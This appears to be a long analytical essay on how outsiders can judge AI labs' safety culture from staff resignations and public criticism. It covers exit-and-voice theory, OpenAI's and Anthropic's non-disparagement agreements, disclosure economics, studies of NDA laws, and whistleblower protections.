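The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how people respond when an organisation lets them down in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He considered customers whose supplier's goods get worse, members of a badly led union, and parents at a failing school. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes some people stay and argue when they could easily leave.

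Hirschman thought that exit tends to weaken voice. When dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people who complained, and its officials may well prefer that.

Hirschman's theory starts from an organisation in decline. Jeffrey Ian Ross objects that Hirschman said little about members who discover that an organisation's stated mission doesn't match its daily work. That mismatch may have existed since they joined, so Ross's point extends the theory to labs that were never as careful as their recruits believed.

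The political theorist Brian Barry raised a different objection in 1974, arguing that leaving and speaking out are separate decisions, so a person can also leave while complaining, or stay and keep quiet. An AI lab can therefore have four kinds of dissatisfied employee. Outsiders easily see those who resign and criticise the lab, sometimes hear from current staff who object openly, and learn almost nothing about those who leave or stay in silence.

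People have less reason to leave when speaking up works. In November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. Their slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", reads as a threat to walk out. Altman came back, so the staff had no need to carry it out. A count of resignations would therefore miss one of the strongest uses of employee power at any AI lab. The employees were opposing a board whose most safety-minded members had wanted Altman gone, so successful pressure from staff does not always favour caution.

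Political scientists have since built mathematical models of Hirschman's idea, in which a complaint succeeds only if the person complaining has a good alternative to staying and the organisation would lose more from that person leaving than from giving way. AI researchers easily meet the first condition, because rivals want to hire them. The second is harder for safety staff to meet, because leaders who put little value on safety work lose little if the people doing it leave. Safety staff would then have the least influence at the labs where it is most needed, although leaders there may still fear bad publicity.

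Critics of these models reply that people who cannot easily leave have more reason to organise, because complaining together is the only way they can improve their situation. A researcher with years of shares still to earn is partly in that position. High pay could therefore lead to fewer resignations and more internal argument at a lab.

Someone loyal to a lab's mission may put up with a lot before resigning, so the resignation can come long after the problem began. If several loyal people have similar limits, they may also leave at about the same time, and outsiders would then see a sudden wave of resignations even though the culture had been getting worse gradually.

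### Staying to keep influence

People also stay because they expect to do more good inside. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) reviews the debate among American lawyers and commentators after the 2016 presidential election over whether officials should serve under Donald Trump. Some thought responsible people had a duty to serve because they could restrain abuses. Susan Hennessey, one of them, argued that staying home to protect one's integrity would not make the world safer. Benjamin Wittes held that resigning over a specific illegal order was far more powerful than resigning in anticipation of abuses. An official who took that advice would stay, even under a government he distrusted, until he received such an order.

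The opposing argument is that staying changes the person who stays. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, warned that officials who remain may become complicit, grow used to wrongdoing, and help their colleagues grow used to it. He accepted that staying could be the only chance to make a bad policy less bad. But on Clark's account of his argument, an official can do this only in a workplace that leaves some room for resistance. If safety researchers reason the same way, a resignation may mean that they can no longer resist from within. The lab may have treated safety poorly for years before that.

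When Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI, he also gave his colleagues reasons to stay. He told them the company needed employees who cared deeply about its mission, and he called working there "an incredibly high impact opportunity". The Obsolete Newsletter spelled out the reasoning. If AGI is only years away and few laws bind the company that builds it, a handful of careful people inside it could matter enormously. By that logic, some of the most worried people at a lab will be among the last to leave. But the belief is also convenient for anyone with a large salary, and an outsider can't easily tell whether someone who stays is acting on conviction.

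The same reasoning discourages leavers from speaking. The newsletter's author argues that public criticism puts pressure on a lab but also deters safety-minded people who might have applied for the vacant job. Losing those applicants matters little if the lab's leaders will never change their minds, but if the leaders can still be persuaded, a leaver who wants the lab to become safer has a reason to be polite.

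### When the people who object are gone

Brundage also wrote that some colleagues were sad to see him go because he had often been willing to raise concerns. He took this to mean they saw downsides to speaking up, and told them that people nearly always overestimate those downsides. Even if he was right, his colleagues believed they were losing someone who would say what others would not. In her own farewell message, Campbell wrote that "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture" had unsettled her, so earlier departures were part of what she thought had gone wrong.

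Losing a few such people can make a large difference. Suppose that 5 of a lab's 20 safety staff are willing to object to a rushed launch in front of their managers, and the lab picks 4 of the 20 at random to review each launch. Each review has a 72% chance of including at least one person who will object. If three of the five resign, the chance falls to 43%. If the lab then replaces them with three people who keep quiet, it falls to 37%. The lab is now much less likely to hear an objection, even though its managers, written policy and number of safety staff are the same as before.

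Departures can therefore cause a decline in safety culture that had not begun when people left. An outsider who takes a wave of resignations as proof that the culture has already collapsed may be wrong, but still have good reason to worry about the following year. Resignations may stop that year even if the culture is getting worse, because most of the people who would have resigned have already left.

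Hiring can have the same effect. OpenAI grew from 770 employees to about 1,700 in the year after the attempt to remove Altman. Even if nobody had left, the original 770 would have made up only about 45% of the company at the end of that year. A lab that doubles in size every year can change its culture through the people it recruits, and that change will not show up in a count of resignations.

### Which leavers speak

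In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck counted how many of the American officials who resigned in the twentieth century had publicly criticised the government, and compared them with British ministers and officials. Criticism counted as a protest only if it was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" and came between six months before the resignation and two years after it. Shapiro gives the main results in a critical review of the book (*Book Review*, 1976).

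| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned in public protest | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Left quietly | 91.3% | 46.2% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet leavers who later did so | 20% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8% of American officials who protested when they resigned returned to government in any capacity, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. The smallest group of protesters that would produce both 11.8% and 3% is 34 people, of whom 3% is one person, so these percentages may rest on very few cases. Weisband and Franck concluded that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward" for independence. Davis (2017) quotes this line in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, then advises officials not to quit in protest. He writes that an official who must leave does best to cite health or family and give no hint of a dispute.

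A quiet departure can be a protest. Anthony Lake and three other aides left Henry Kissinger's staff in 1970, when officials were resigning over the invasion of Cambodia, and did not publicise their reason, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017). But not all quiet leavers are necessarily protesting. Shapiro pointed out that the figures cannot show whether a quiet official left on principle or was simply tired of Washington. They also cannot show why protesters failed to return. Some may have been shut out, but others may have lost interest in government or belonged to the party that lost the next election.

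Shapiro also thought the differences between the two political systems made the comparison nearly meaningless. A British minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament and becomes useful to the opposition, while an American cabinet member who resigns loses a job. British resigners were about six times as likely to protest as American ones, but this is unlikely to mean that British governments were six times as bad. The comparison is a poor test of national character, but it is useful for thinking about labs because it suggests how much the share of leavers who speak can depend on what happens to them next.

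The percentages don't transfer to AI labs. Weisband and Franck studied officials whose careers often depended on returning to a single employer, whereas an AI researcher can go to a rival, a non-profit or a university. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI in public and had a job at Anthropic the same month. That makes researchers more like the British ministers, although contracts that forbid criticism reduce the similarity. At the American rate, there would be about 11 leavers for each public critic, including the critic, and at the British rate about two.

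Customs can also change within a country. Clark found more than 100 officials who resigned on principle during Trump's first term. Many explained themselves in letters or newspaper essays, and many acted together. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* lists 72 more from the early months of the second term. CREW is a campaigning watchdog group that was looking for protests, and neither count includes officials who left quietly, so the counts can't be used to update the 8.7%. But they do suggest that American officials find public protest easier to imagine than they did in 1975. If the same change happened at AI labs, the number of public critics would rise even if safety and turnover stayed the same.

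People who speak out when they leave differ from silent leavers in other ways too. *When Outside Directors Resign* summarises a study by Michael Dewally and Sarah Peck of outside directors who quit company boards, which found that those who left quietly were more often retirees or much older executives. Age and career stage may likewise affect which AI researchers speak, for reasons unrelated to how their lab treats a failed test.

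### From statement to headline

Campbell's message to her colleagues was restrained. She wrote that she could pursue safe AGI more effectively from outside, now that Brundage had left and his team no longer existed. She described herself as "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year without saying which ones, and asked colleagues to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Futurism's report began by saying that yet another OpenAI researcher had left amid concerns about the company's safety practices. She did raise a concern about safety, but it was about systems that did not exist yet. A reader who saw only the report's first line would think she had accused OpenAI of carelessness with its existing systems.

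Brundage's farewell was milder still. He called OpenAI an exciting place to work and was careful not to single it out when he warned about cutting corners. The Obsolete Newsletter acknowledged that he might have few complaints, but looked for signs of frustration between the lines and may have found some. He wrote that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and one commentator took this to mean that they weren't listening. Such readings leave no way for a farewell to count in a lab's favour. If a harsh farewell is evidence of a weak safety culture, a mild one has to be at least slight evidence against it, though it may be very slight because so many leavers have reasons to be polite.

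Even people who know the labs well disagree about how many leavers were protesting. In one online discussion, a participant had the impression that only one or two of the safety staff who quit leading labs had done so in protest at poor safety policies, and that none of those had seen staying as a real option. The others, he or she thought, had left because they expected to be more effective elsewhere. A second participant counted about six people who had strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced their departures. He conceded that it was hard to say they had quit in order to protest, but said they had certainly used the occasion to do so. A former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but that bad safety policies had not.

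This quarrel is partly about the word "policies". Someone who distrusts a lab's leaders is judging its safety culture, even if they object to no written rule, so the count of one or two is too narrow for a study of culture. The count of six has a different weakness. What those six people said is equally valuable as testimony whatever made them leave, but giving up a job makes a complaint more credible only if the complaint was the reason for leaving.

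Whether a leaver counts as a protester also depends on how long after the departure one looks. On the day Brundage left OpenAI, he looked like a quiet leaver with a few reservations, but one participant thought his blog posts since then had been harsh about the company. Under Weisband and Franck's two-year rule, those posts could make him a protester.

### What low attrition can mean

A lab that loses few safety staff might have a strong safety culture, but it might also have staff who can't afford to leave. Labs pay partly in shares that employees earn over several years, and those who leave early give up the shares they haven't yet earned. When a lab's value is rising fast, those shares can be worth more than any rival's offer. SignalFire's high retention figure for Anthropic comes from a period when the company's value was climbing steeply, so it doesn't show whether staff stayed for the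 mission or the shares.

Hiring can also keep attrition low. People who thought that no company should build frontier AI had little reason to apply to Anthropic, so most applicants were already willing to help build it. Such a lab would have low attrition even if its testing were mediocre, because its staff would have few disagreements with its leaders to resign over. Like-minded staff may also be slow to notice a problem they are all inclined to excuse.

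Some employees who disagree with their lab stay because they hope to change it. They keep attrition low while that hope lasts, but a single lost argument may end it for many of them at once. A lab with contented staff could therefore have the same retention rate as one where many people are waiting for one last decision before choosing whether to leave.

Some of these explanations predict different behaviour. If staff stay for their shares, departures should jump after large blocks vest or after employees get a chance to sell. If they stay for influence, departures should follow defeats, such as a launch that went ahead over the safety team's objections. If they stay because they are content, they should keep turning down better-paid jobs even after selling their shares. To test these predictions, an outsider would need to know when shares vested, who lost which argument and who turned down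 an offer, and labs publish none of this.

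## Agreements that forbid criticism, and what silence then shows

A former employee who says nothing critical may have no complaints, or may have promised not to voice them. In May 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company had been asking departing employees to make such a promise.

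### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI gave departing employees a document containing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality clause covered the document, so a signatory who even mentioned the agreement broke its terms. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the shares or similar units they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, believed he was giving up a very large sum.

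The threat to take back vested equity was the unusual part. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) cites a survey in which 57% of American workers had some kind of non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and 88% of firms used one for at least some staff. NDAs are so common that finding one at a lab is hardly any evidence about that lab. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

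The exit agreement is some evidence about OpenAI's culture, regardless of who resigned or why, because a lifelong ban on criticism discourages the openness about mistakes that the nuclear panel asked for. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, so the agreement is poor evidence that the culture got worse in 2024.

The day after Piper's story appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the company's documents, and that he should have known about it but had not. The following Wednesday, Piper published a second story in Vox, based on leaked documents that made his account harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. On 10 April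 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those papers contained the same 60-day condition, and also let the company cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and decide which employees could sell.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, because chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of lying directly to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The declaration adds some evidence to the documents but doesn't establish what Altman knew.

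Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never took back vested equity, may well be true, but the company also pressured at least one leaver by threatening to exclude him from share sales. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff usually have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. When this leaver declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers warning that he could not take part in future sales unless he signed. He would have kept his shares but had no obvious way to sell them. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. The documents also show that in two cases the offer expired after seven days, and that OpenAI pushed back when leavers asked for more time to find a lawyer.

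OpenAI then apologised, promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and said it was releasing former employees from the old ones, except where the agreement was mutual and the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Piper later wrote that this exception covered Sutskever, and probably the people who had left OpenAI to lead Anthropic. In his farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. If Piper is right, Sutskever's lack of later criticism and the restraint of Anthropic's founders are almost worthless as evidence about the company.

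In addition to the complaints about exit terms, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators. They also said the agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

### Working out who is still bound

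Signatories had also promised to keep the agreement itself secret, so outsiders could not tell who had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published soon after Piper's stories, listed more than 500 former employees who might have signed. Only five of them had publicly said they had been released from it. Some of the others were by then evaluating or regulating AI, including at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. A secret promise never to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest in such a job.

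The post borrowed its method from the "warrant canary" used in telecommunications. An American agency can order a company to hand over customer data and forbid it to mention the order, so some companies posted a notice that they had never received one, which they could take down if an order came. The post invited former OpenAI staff who were not barred from criticizing the company to say so in public. One participant in the discussion gave the example of three imaginary former employees, Alice, Bob and Joe. If Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

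How much we can infer from a former employee's silence depends on how readily people speak up when they are free to. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice is still bound by an agreement not to criticize the lab, and that 90% of people released from such agreements would say so when asked. If Alice is asked and stays silent, the chance that she is still bound rises to 91%. If only 10% of released people would say so, it rises to just 53%.

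Piper thought the second case was closer to the truth. She replied to the post that she was confident OpenAI had released most people, and that the overwhelming majority of those who got the email had made no immediate public comment. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the releases all later told her that OpenAI had freed them. These were people willing to talk to a reporter, but she saw no reason why OpenAI would have freed only them. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of the agreements, added that most people don't want to be publicly linked to a controversy and aren't inclined to attack an old employer anyway.

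The wording of the releases also discouraged people from announcing them. Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email that cancelled the ban on criticising the company but not the ban on mentioning that restriction. On a strict reading, they still could not say that they had once been forbidden to criticise the company, and they asked OpenAI for permission before doing so. Others got an email saying that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

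The agreement contained a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. The post interpreted this as a ban on anything that might harm the business, which could include advocating regulation. Hilton thought it only stopped people from poaching OpenAI's business relationships, and the post includes his objection without accepting it. The dispute matters little for former employees who wanted to criticise OpenAI, because a separate sentence banned disparaging statements. It matters more for someone who writes safety standards that would cost OpenAI money.

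### Pressures that remain without the clause

Beth Barnes, who leads the evaluator METR, signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. She wrote in a comment under the same post that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected what she did. She had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and lawyers had since told her the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She still thought many researchers, herself included, felt unable to criticise labs openly, and she named three stronger causes.

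A confidentiality agreement, in which a person promises not to disclose a company's internal information, already rules out any criticism based on what the person saw at work. A ban on disparagement then adds only a restriction on criticism based on public information, which an outsider could offer just as well.

Labs can also deter critics informally, by becoming less willing to collaborate, enforcing confidentiality more strictly against them, or making life harder for their friends who still work there. Dismissals can deter criticism too, and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 feared that theirs had. The last cause on Barnes's list is a wish to be seen as a neutral expert rather than a campaigner.

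Barnes had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, so she had less to lose than someone who left while still holding some. Her organisation also needs the labs' cooperation to test their models, so informal power and neutrality probably matter more to her than to someone who has gone to teach at a university. But confidentiality affects nearly everyone who has worked at a lab, and it may explain why so many farewell messages are vague. Campbell, for instance, may not have specified her concerns about OpenAI because she had nothing specific in mind, or because she had promised confidentiality.

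### Similar agreements at Anthropic

In mid-2024 a participant in an online discussion, citing private information, claimed that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The participant knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, which typically offer extra pay to people a company dismisses or lays off, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms on 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the promise against people who raised safety concerns.

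McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 disputed this, writing that their agreement had very explicitly forbidden them to mention it. Anthropic had since released this person from the whole agreement. The company then said that it did not deny having used secret non-disparagement agreements and that everyone was now free to disclose them, but that it would continue to honour its obligations under mutual agreements. Anthropic had never offered such terms to another person, who left in June 2023.

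A participant who had run a start-up defended the practice as routine. Standard severance templates from an investor and a law firm had contained both clauses, and a person who turns down severance loses a few weeks' or months' extra pay but nothing they have already earned. That is a good reason to judge Anthropic's terms less harshly than OpenAI's, since people lost much less money by refusing. It makes less difference to an outsider trying to interpret silence, because departing employees who accepted the money were just as quiet, and nobody outside the company knows how many did.

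### The terms in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has since put its promise in writing. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main document on severe risks, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Anthropic may still use non-disparagement clauses for other subjects, but they can't stop signatories from revealing that the clauses exist. A departing employee who signed such a clause and thought a manager had lied about a budget might therefore have to work out whether this counts as a safety concern.

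OpenAI's promise of May 2024 removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers but left the confidentiality terms in place. Its revised policy on raising concerns, published in January 2026, forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and lets staff report to outside authorities at any time without warning the company first (OpenAI, 2026). The policy also lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. OpenAI explained in the accompanying announcement that confidentiality agreements still prevent current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. A former employee can now write an essay arguing that OpenAI is careless, but may have to leave out the internal test results that would prove it.

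In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) noted that no whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at OpenAI had become public since that summer. There may have been none, or the people involved may not have felt able to speak.

### How to reason about silence

Economists have studied when silence should count against someone. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it at no cost. For example, ten used cars might have quality scores from 1 to 10. If buyers assume that a car with no certificate is average, a 5.5, the owner of every car from 6 upwards will produce a certificate. The average of the uncertified cars is then only 3, so the owners of the 4 and the 5 produce theirs too. This continues until only the worst car has no certificate, so buyers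 are right to assume that a car without one is the worst.

If every former employee who was free to speak said so, those who stayed quiet would be the ones still bound. Warrant canaries rely on the same reasoning. It also implies that a lab with a sound safety culture should want its former employees to be free to criticise it, because their not doing so would then count in its favour. A lab that keeps a ban on criticism gives up that benefit, though it may have an innocent reason, such as fear of false accusations that it could not answer without risking a lawsuit.

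Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why the argument can fail. In his model, some managers have received no news about their company and can't prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether a manager has bad news or none, so managers with bad news can stay silent without giving it away. Former employees who agreed not to criticize a lab create similar confusion, because their silence looks the same as that of people with no complaint. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* applies the idea to employers in general and proposes that the more widely firms use NDAs, the less a job seeker can learn from an absence of bad news.

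Suppose that half of the people who leave a lab have a serious grievance about safety, that only people with a grievance criticise the lab, and that half of them do so when they are free to speak. Of 100 leavers, 25 speak and 75 stay silent. Of those 75, 25 have a grievance, so silence lowers the chance that a leaver has one from 50% to 33%. Now suppose that all 100 have signed agreements not to criticise the lab, and that only 5% of those with a grievance speak anyway. Two or three people speak, and silence lowers the chance of a grievance only to 49%.

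| An aggrieved leaver speaks with probability | Chance that a silent leaver has a grievance | Aggrieved leavers for each public critic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (free to speak) | 33% | 2 |
| 10% (no ban, but other pressures) | 47% | 10 |
| 5% (under a ban) | 49% | 20 |

The middle row represents a lab that has dropped its ban on criticism but where the pressures Barnes described remain. If she is right about their strength, silence was nearly uninformative before OpenAI released former employees from its ban, and it still is.

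A ban on criticism changes what silence shows much more when many people leave. Suppose 20% of leavers have a grievance at a sound lab and 60% do at a troubled one, and ten people leave without any of them speaking out. If they were free to speak, their silence is about 12 times as likely at the sound lab as at the troubled one, which would be strong evidence in the lab's favour. If they were under a ban, it is only 1.2 times as likely. Both figures assume that the ten decide independently, so the 12 is probably too high.

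Barnes supported a proposal that could make silence more informative without requiring anyone to resign. A lab would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections. If staff trusted the system, a marked promise with no corrections would be better evidence than the promise alone.

### What workers disclosed when the law changed

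The speaking rates in the table are invented. The best evidence on how much speech such contracts suppress comes from three American states that limited them after the #MeToo movement exposed how companies used NDAs to hide sexual harassment. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. California's was the broadest, because it covered all unlawful acts in the workplace and applied to agreements already signed.

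Sockin and colleagues studied millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where current and former employees rate their employers. NDAs are more common in some industries than in others, from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. The researchers tested whether, after the laws changed, reviews became more negative in industries where NDAs were common than in those where they were rare, and whether this gap grew more in the three states than in states that hadn't changed their laws. They did this because a simple before-and-after comparison would have included the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

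The study appeared in a scientific journal in 2026, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives its final results. Average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at firms that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section of each review that lists an employer's faults became about 8% longer, while the section on its merits stayed the same length. In the 2022 version of the paper, reviewers also became 20% less likely to conceal details about themselves, such as their job title.

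Sockin and colleagues think it more likely that people were reporting what had been happening all along than that workplaces had just become worse, since a law that exposes misconduct should discourage it. Complaints to federal agencies about discrimination and unsafe conditions also rose. *Building Human Capital* cites a separate 2025 study that found a substantial increase in workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. But Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the change in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, and many workers may never have heard of the laws themselves.

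These results give a rough estimate for the example. If 57% of workers had an NDA, and the laws freed them all completely, a 24% rise in mentions of harassment implies that workers with an NDA had been mentioning it about two-thirds as often as workers without one. If a lab's ban had the same effect, a leaver with a grievance who would speak half the time when free would speak a third of the time when bound. Silence would then lower the chance of a grievance from 50% to 40%, so it would still be evidence, though weaker than without the ban.

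The effect at the labs was probably stronger. The state laws protected only statements about unlawful conduct, so they only partly freed workers to speak. Glassdoor reviewers can stay anonymous, while a safety researcher who criticises a lab from the inside is easier to identify, as one of perhaps a few dozen people. Few of those reviewers had millions of dollars at stake, as some lab employees did.

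The same reasoning applies to comparisons over time. Brundage, Campbell, Hitzig and Robinson all left OpenAI after it had dropped its standard ban on criticism. If former employees under a ban speak out two-thirds as often as those who are free to, dropping the ban raises the number of public critics by half, even if the number of grievances stays the same. With the invented rates of 5% and 50%, the number rises tenfold. Some of the public criticism of OpenAI since May 2024 may therefore reflect greater tolerance of dissent at the company, although a newspaper reader would naturally take it as a sign of decline.

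### What whistleblower laws protect

A contract can't lawfully forbid every disclosure, and new AI laws have widened the exceptions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote in 2025 at the request of the state's governor, recommended protecting whistleblowers as one way to make the industry more transparent. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, it protects whistleblowers who report violations of the law's own requirements or specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety.

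The law also requires an anonymous channel for reports inside the company. AIWI, a non-profit that advises lab employees who want to raise concerns, found in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI's policy met the core requirements but didn't explicitly commit the company to some of the details, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report and a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI noted that OpenAI might be doing these things without writing them down.

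SB 53 mainly protects "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. OpenAI opens its anonymous channel to everybody, but an engineer at another company who noticed a danger outside their own job might not qualify. The law covers reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, but gives no general right to go to a newspaper.

The EU AI Act relies on the EU's whistleblower directive to protect people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers former as well as current employees, and in some cases protects those who go public. According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, people who go public may qualify if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would risk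 retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A researcher who resigns and publishes an essay the next day would usually have to rely on one of the last two conditions.

American federal law leaves larger gaps. The Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, don't protect an employee who complains only inside the company and not to the SEC. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to cover safety concerns that existing statutes miss, especially outside California, but it had not become law by late January 2026, according to AIWI. AIWI also cites research in which more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This may only mean that most whistleblowers try internal channels first, so it isn't necessarily a reason to avoid them.

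The companies have differed on such laws. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

None of these laws generally protects criticism of lawful conduct, and much of what people mean by a poor safety culture is lawful. A lab may give its testers one week instead of three, promote managers who ship quickly, or stop inviting a persistent objector to meetings. Someone who resigned and publicly described such habits, with examples, could be breaking a confidentiality agreement without reporting a crime, a breach of SB 53 or a specific danger. Someone with evidence of a violation is better protected, but mainly when reporting it to an official, who may keep the report confidential, so the public would still see a resignation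 without an explanation.

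## How far to trust the reasons leavers give

Some leavers give their reasons despite the legal risks, and their accounts are the most direct evidence outsiders get about why safety staff quit. But people can misjudge their own reasons, and those who know them may prefer to give different ones. Researchers have studied both problems in ordinary workplaces.

### Triggers and slow grievances

Older theories of turnover assumed that people become dissatisfied, look for other jobs, compare them and leave. In 1994 the management scholars Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell proposed the unfolding model, in which many exits begin with a "shock", a jarring event that makes a person think about leaving. A shock can be good news, and it needn't concern the job. A merger, a pregnancy, a colleague's resignation and an unexpected call from a recruiter all qualify. The model has four routes out of a job:

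- The shock sets off a plan the person already had, such as leaving if a graduate school ever offers a place.
- The shock convinces the person that the employer's values or goals no longer match their own, and they quit without another job lined up.
- The shock prompts the person to compare the job with others, and they leave for a better one.
- There is no shock, and dissatisfaction builds up until the person goes.

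In 1999 Lee, Mitchell and three colleagues surveyed 229 people who had quit large accounting firms, and could place about 93% of them on one of these four routes. This is only modest support for the model, because the routes are broad enough to cover most ways of quitting and the accountants were describing their decisions from memory. The model is still useful here because it separates a person's reasons for leaving from the reasons for the timing.

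Kokotajlo told Goldman that his worries about OpenAI's changing culture began before the boardroom crisis of November 2023. He had already thought about resigning, and regretted not doing so sooner. The crisis was the shock, and he quit the following April. Campbell's shock was Brundage's resignation, which, as Futurism noted, spurred her own. Neither event would have been enough by itself, since hundreds of colleagues lived through both and stayed.

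The timing of a departure can also suggest the wrong cause. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was on leave from his university to work with the Superalignment team when Leike resigned. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he described the news as a shock but added that his two-year leave was due to end that summer anyway. If he had gone home without writing this, a reporter could easily have included him in a list of the departures that followed Leike's.

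### Last-day answers and later ones

Many employers interview departing employees about why they are leaving. In 1969 Joel Lefkowitz and Myron Katz compared the reasons people gave in these interviews with the reasons the same people gave later in a questionnaire, and found that the two often disagreed. In a 1985 study by Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso, 38% of departing employees blamed pay and benefits and 4% blamed their supervisors. When the researchers asked again 18 months later, 12% blamed pay and benefits and 24% blamed their supervisors.

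If the later answers were the honest ones, about five in six of those who left because of a supervisor had given some other reason at the time. They had little to gain from candour and might have needed a reference. But the later answers could be wrong too, because memories fade in 18 months and someone whose next job paid no better might stop thinking of pay as the problem.

This suggests that polite farewells at AI labs understate disputes with leaders. When someone says they are leaving to "spend time with family" or "work more independently", that is only weak evidence that there was no dispute. But the same study also gives reason not to assume that every polite farewell hides a protest, because even after 18 months three-quarters of the leavers did not blame a supervisor.

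A public resignation letter has a different audience from an exit interview, so it may be distorted in other ways.

### Motives that can bend an account

Someone who has given up a well-paid job has a reason to believe that it was worth giving up. In a 1956 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, choose one of two as a gift, and then rate them again. The women rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that some of this shift would appear even if nobody's opinion had changed, because the first ratings were imprecise and the choice gave more information about what each woman already preferred. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect. Still, resigning is a far bigger decision than choosing an appliance, and a leaver may sincerely remember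 the old employer as worse than it seemed at the time. Memos and emails written before the decision would be free of this distortion, but outsiders rarely see them.

Leavers who join or found a competitor have a commercial reason to criticise their old employer. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and helped to found Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs. Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reported that the two had described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Anthropic benefits if customers and recruits think OpenAI is careless. But someone who sincerely thought OpenAI was careless would probably also join or start a lab that promised to be more careful, so we can't infer much about leavers' sincerity from a move to a rival.

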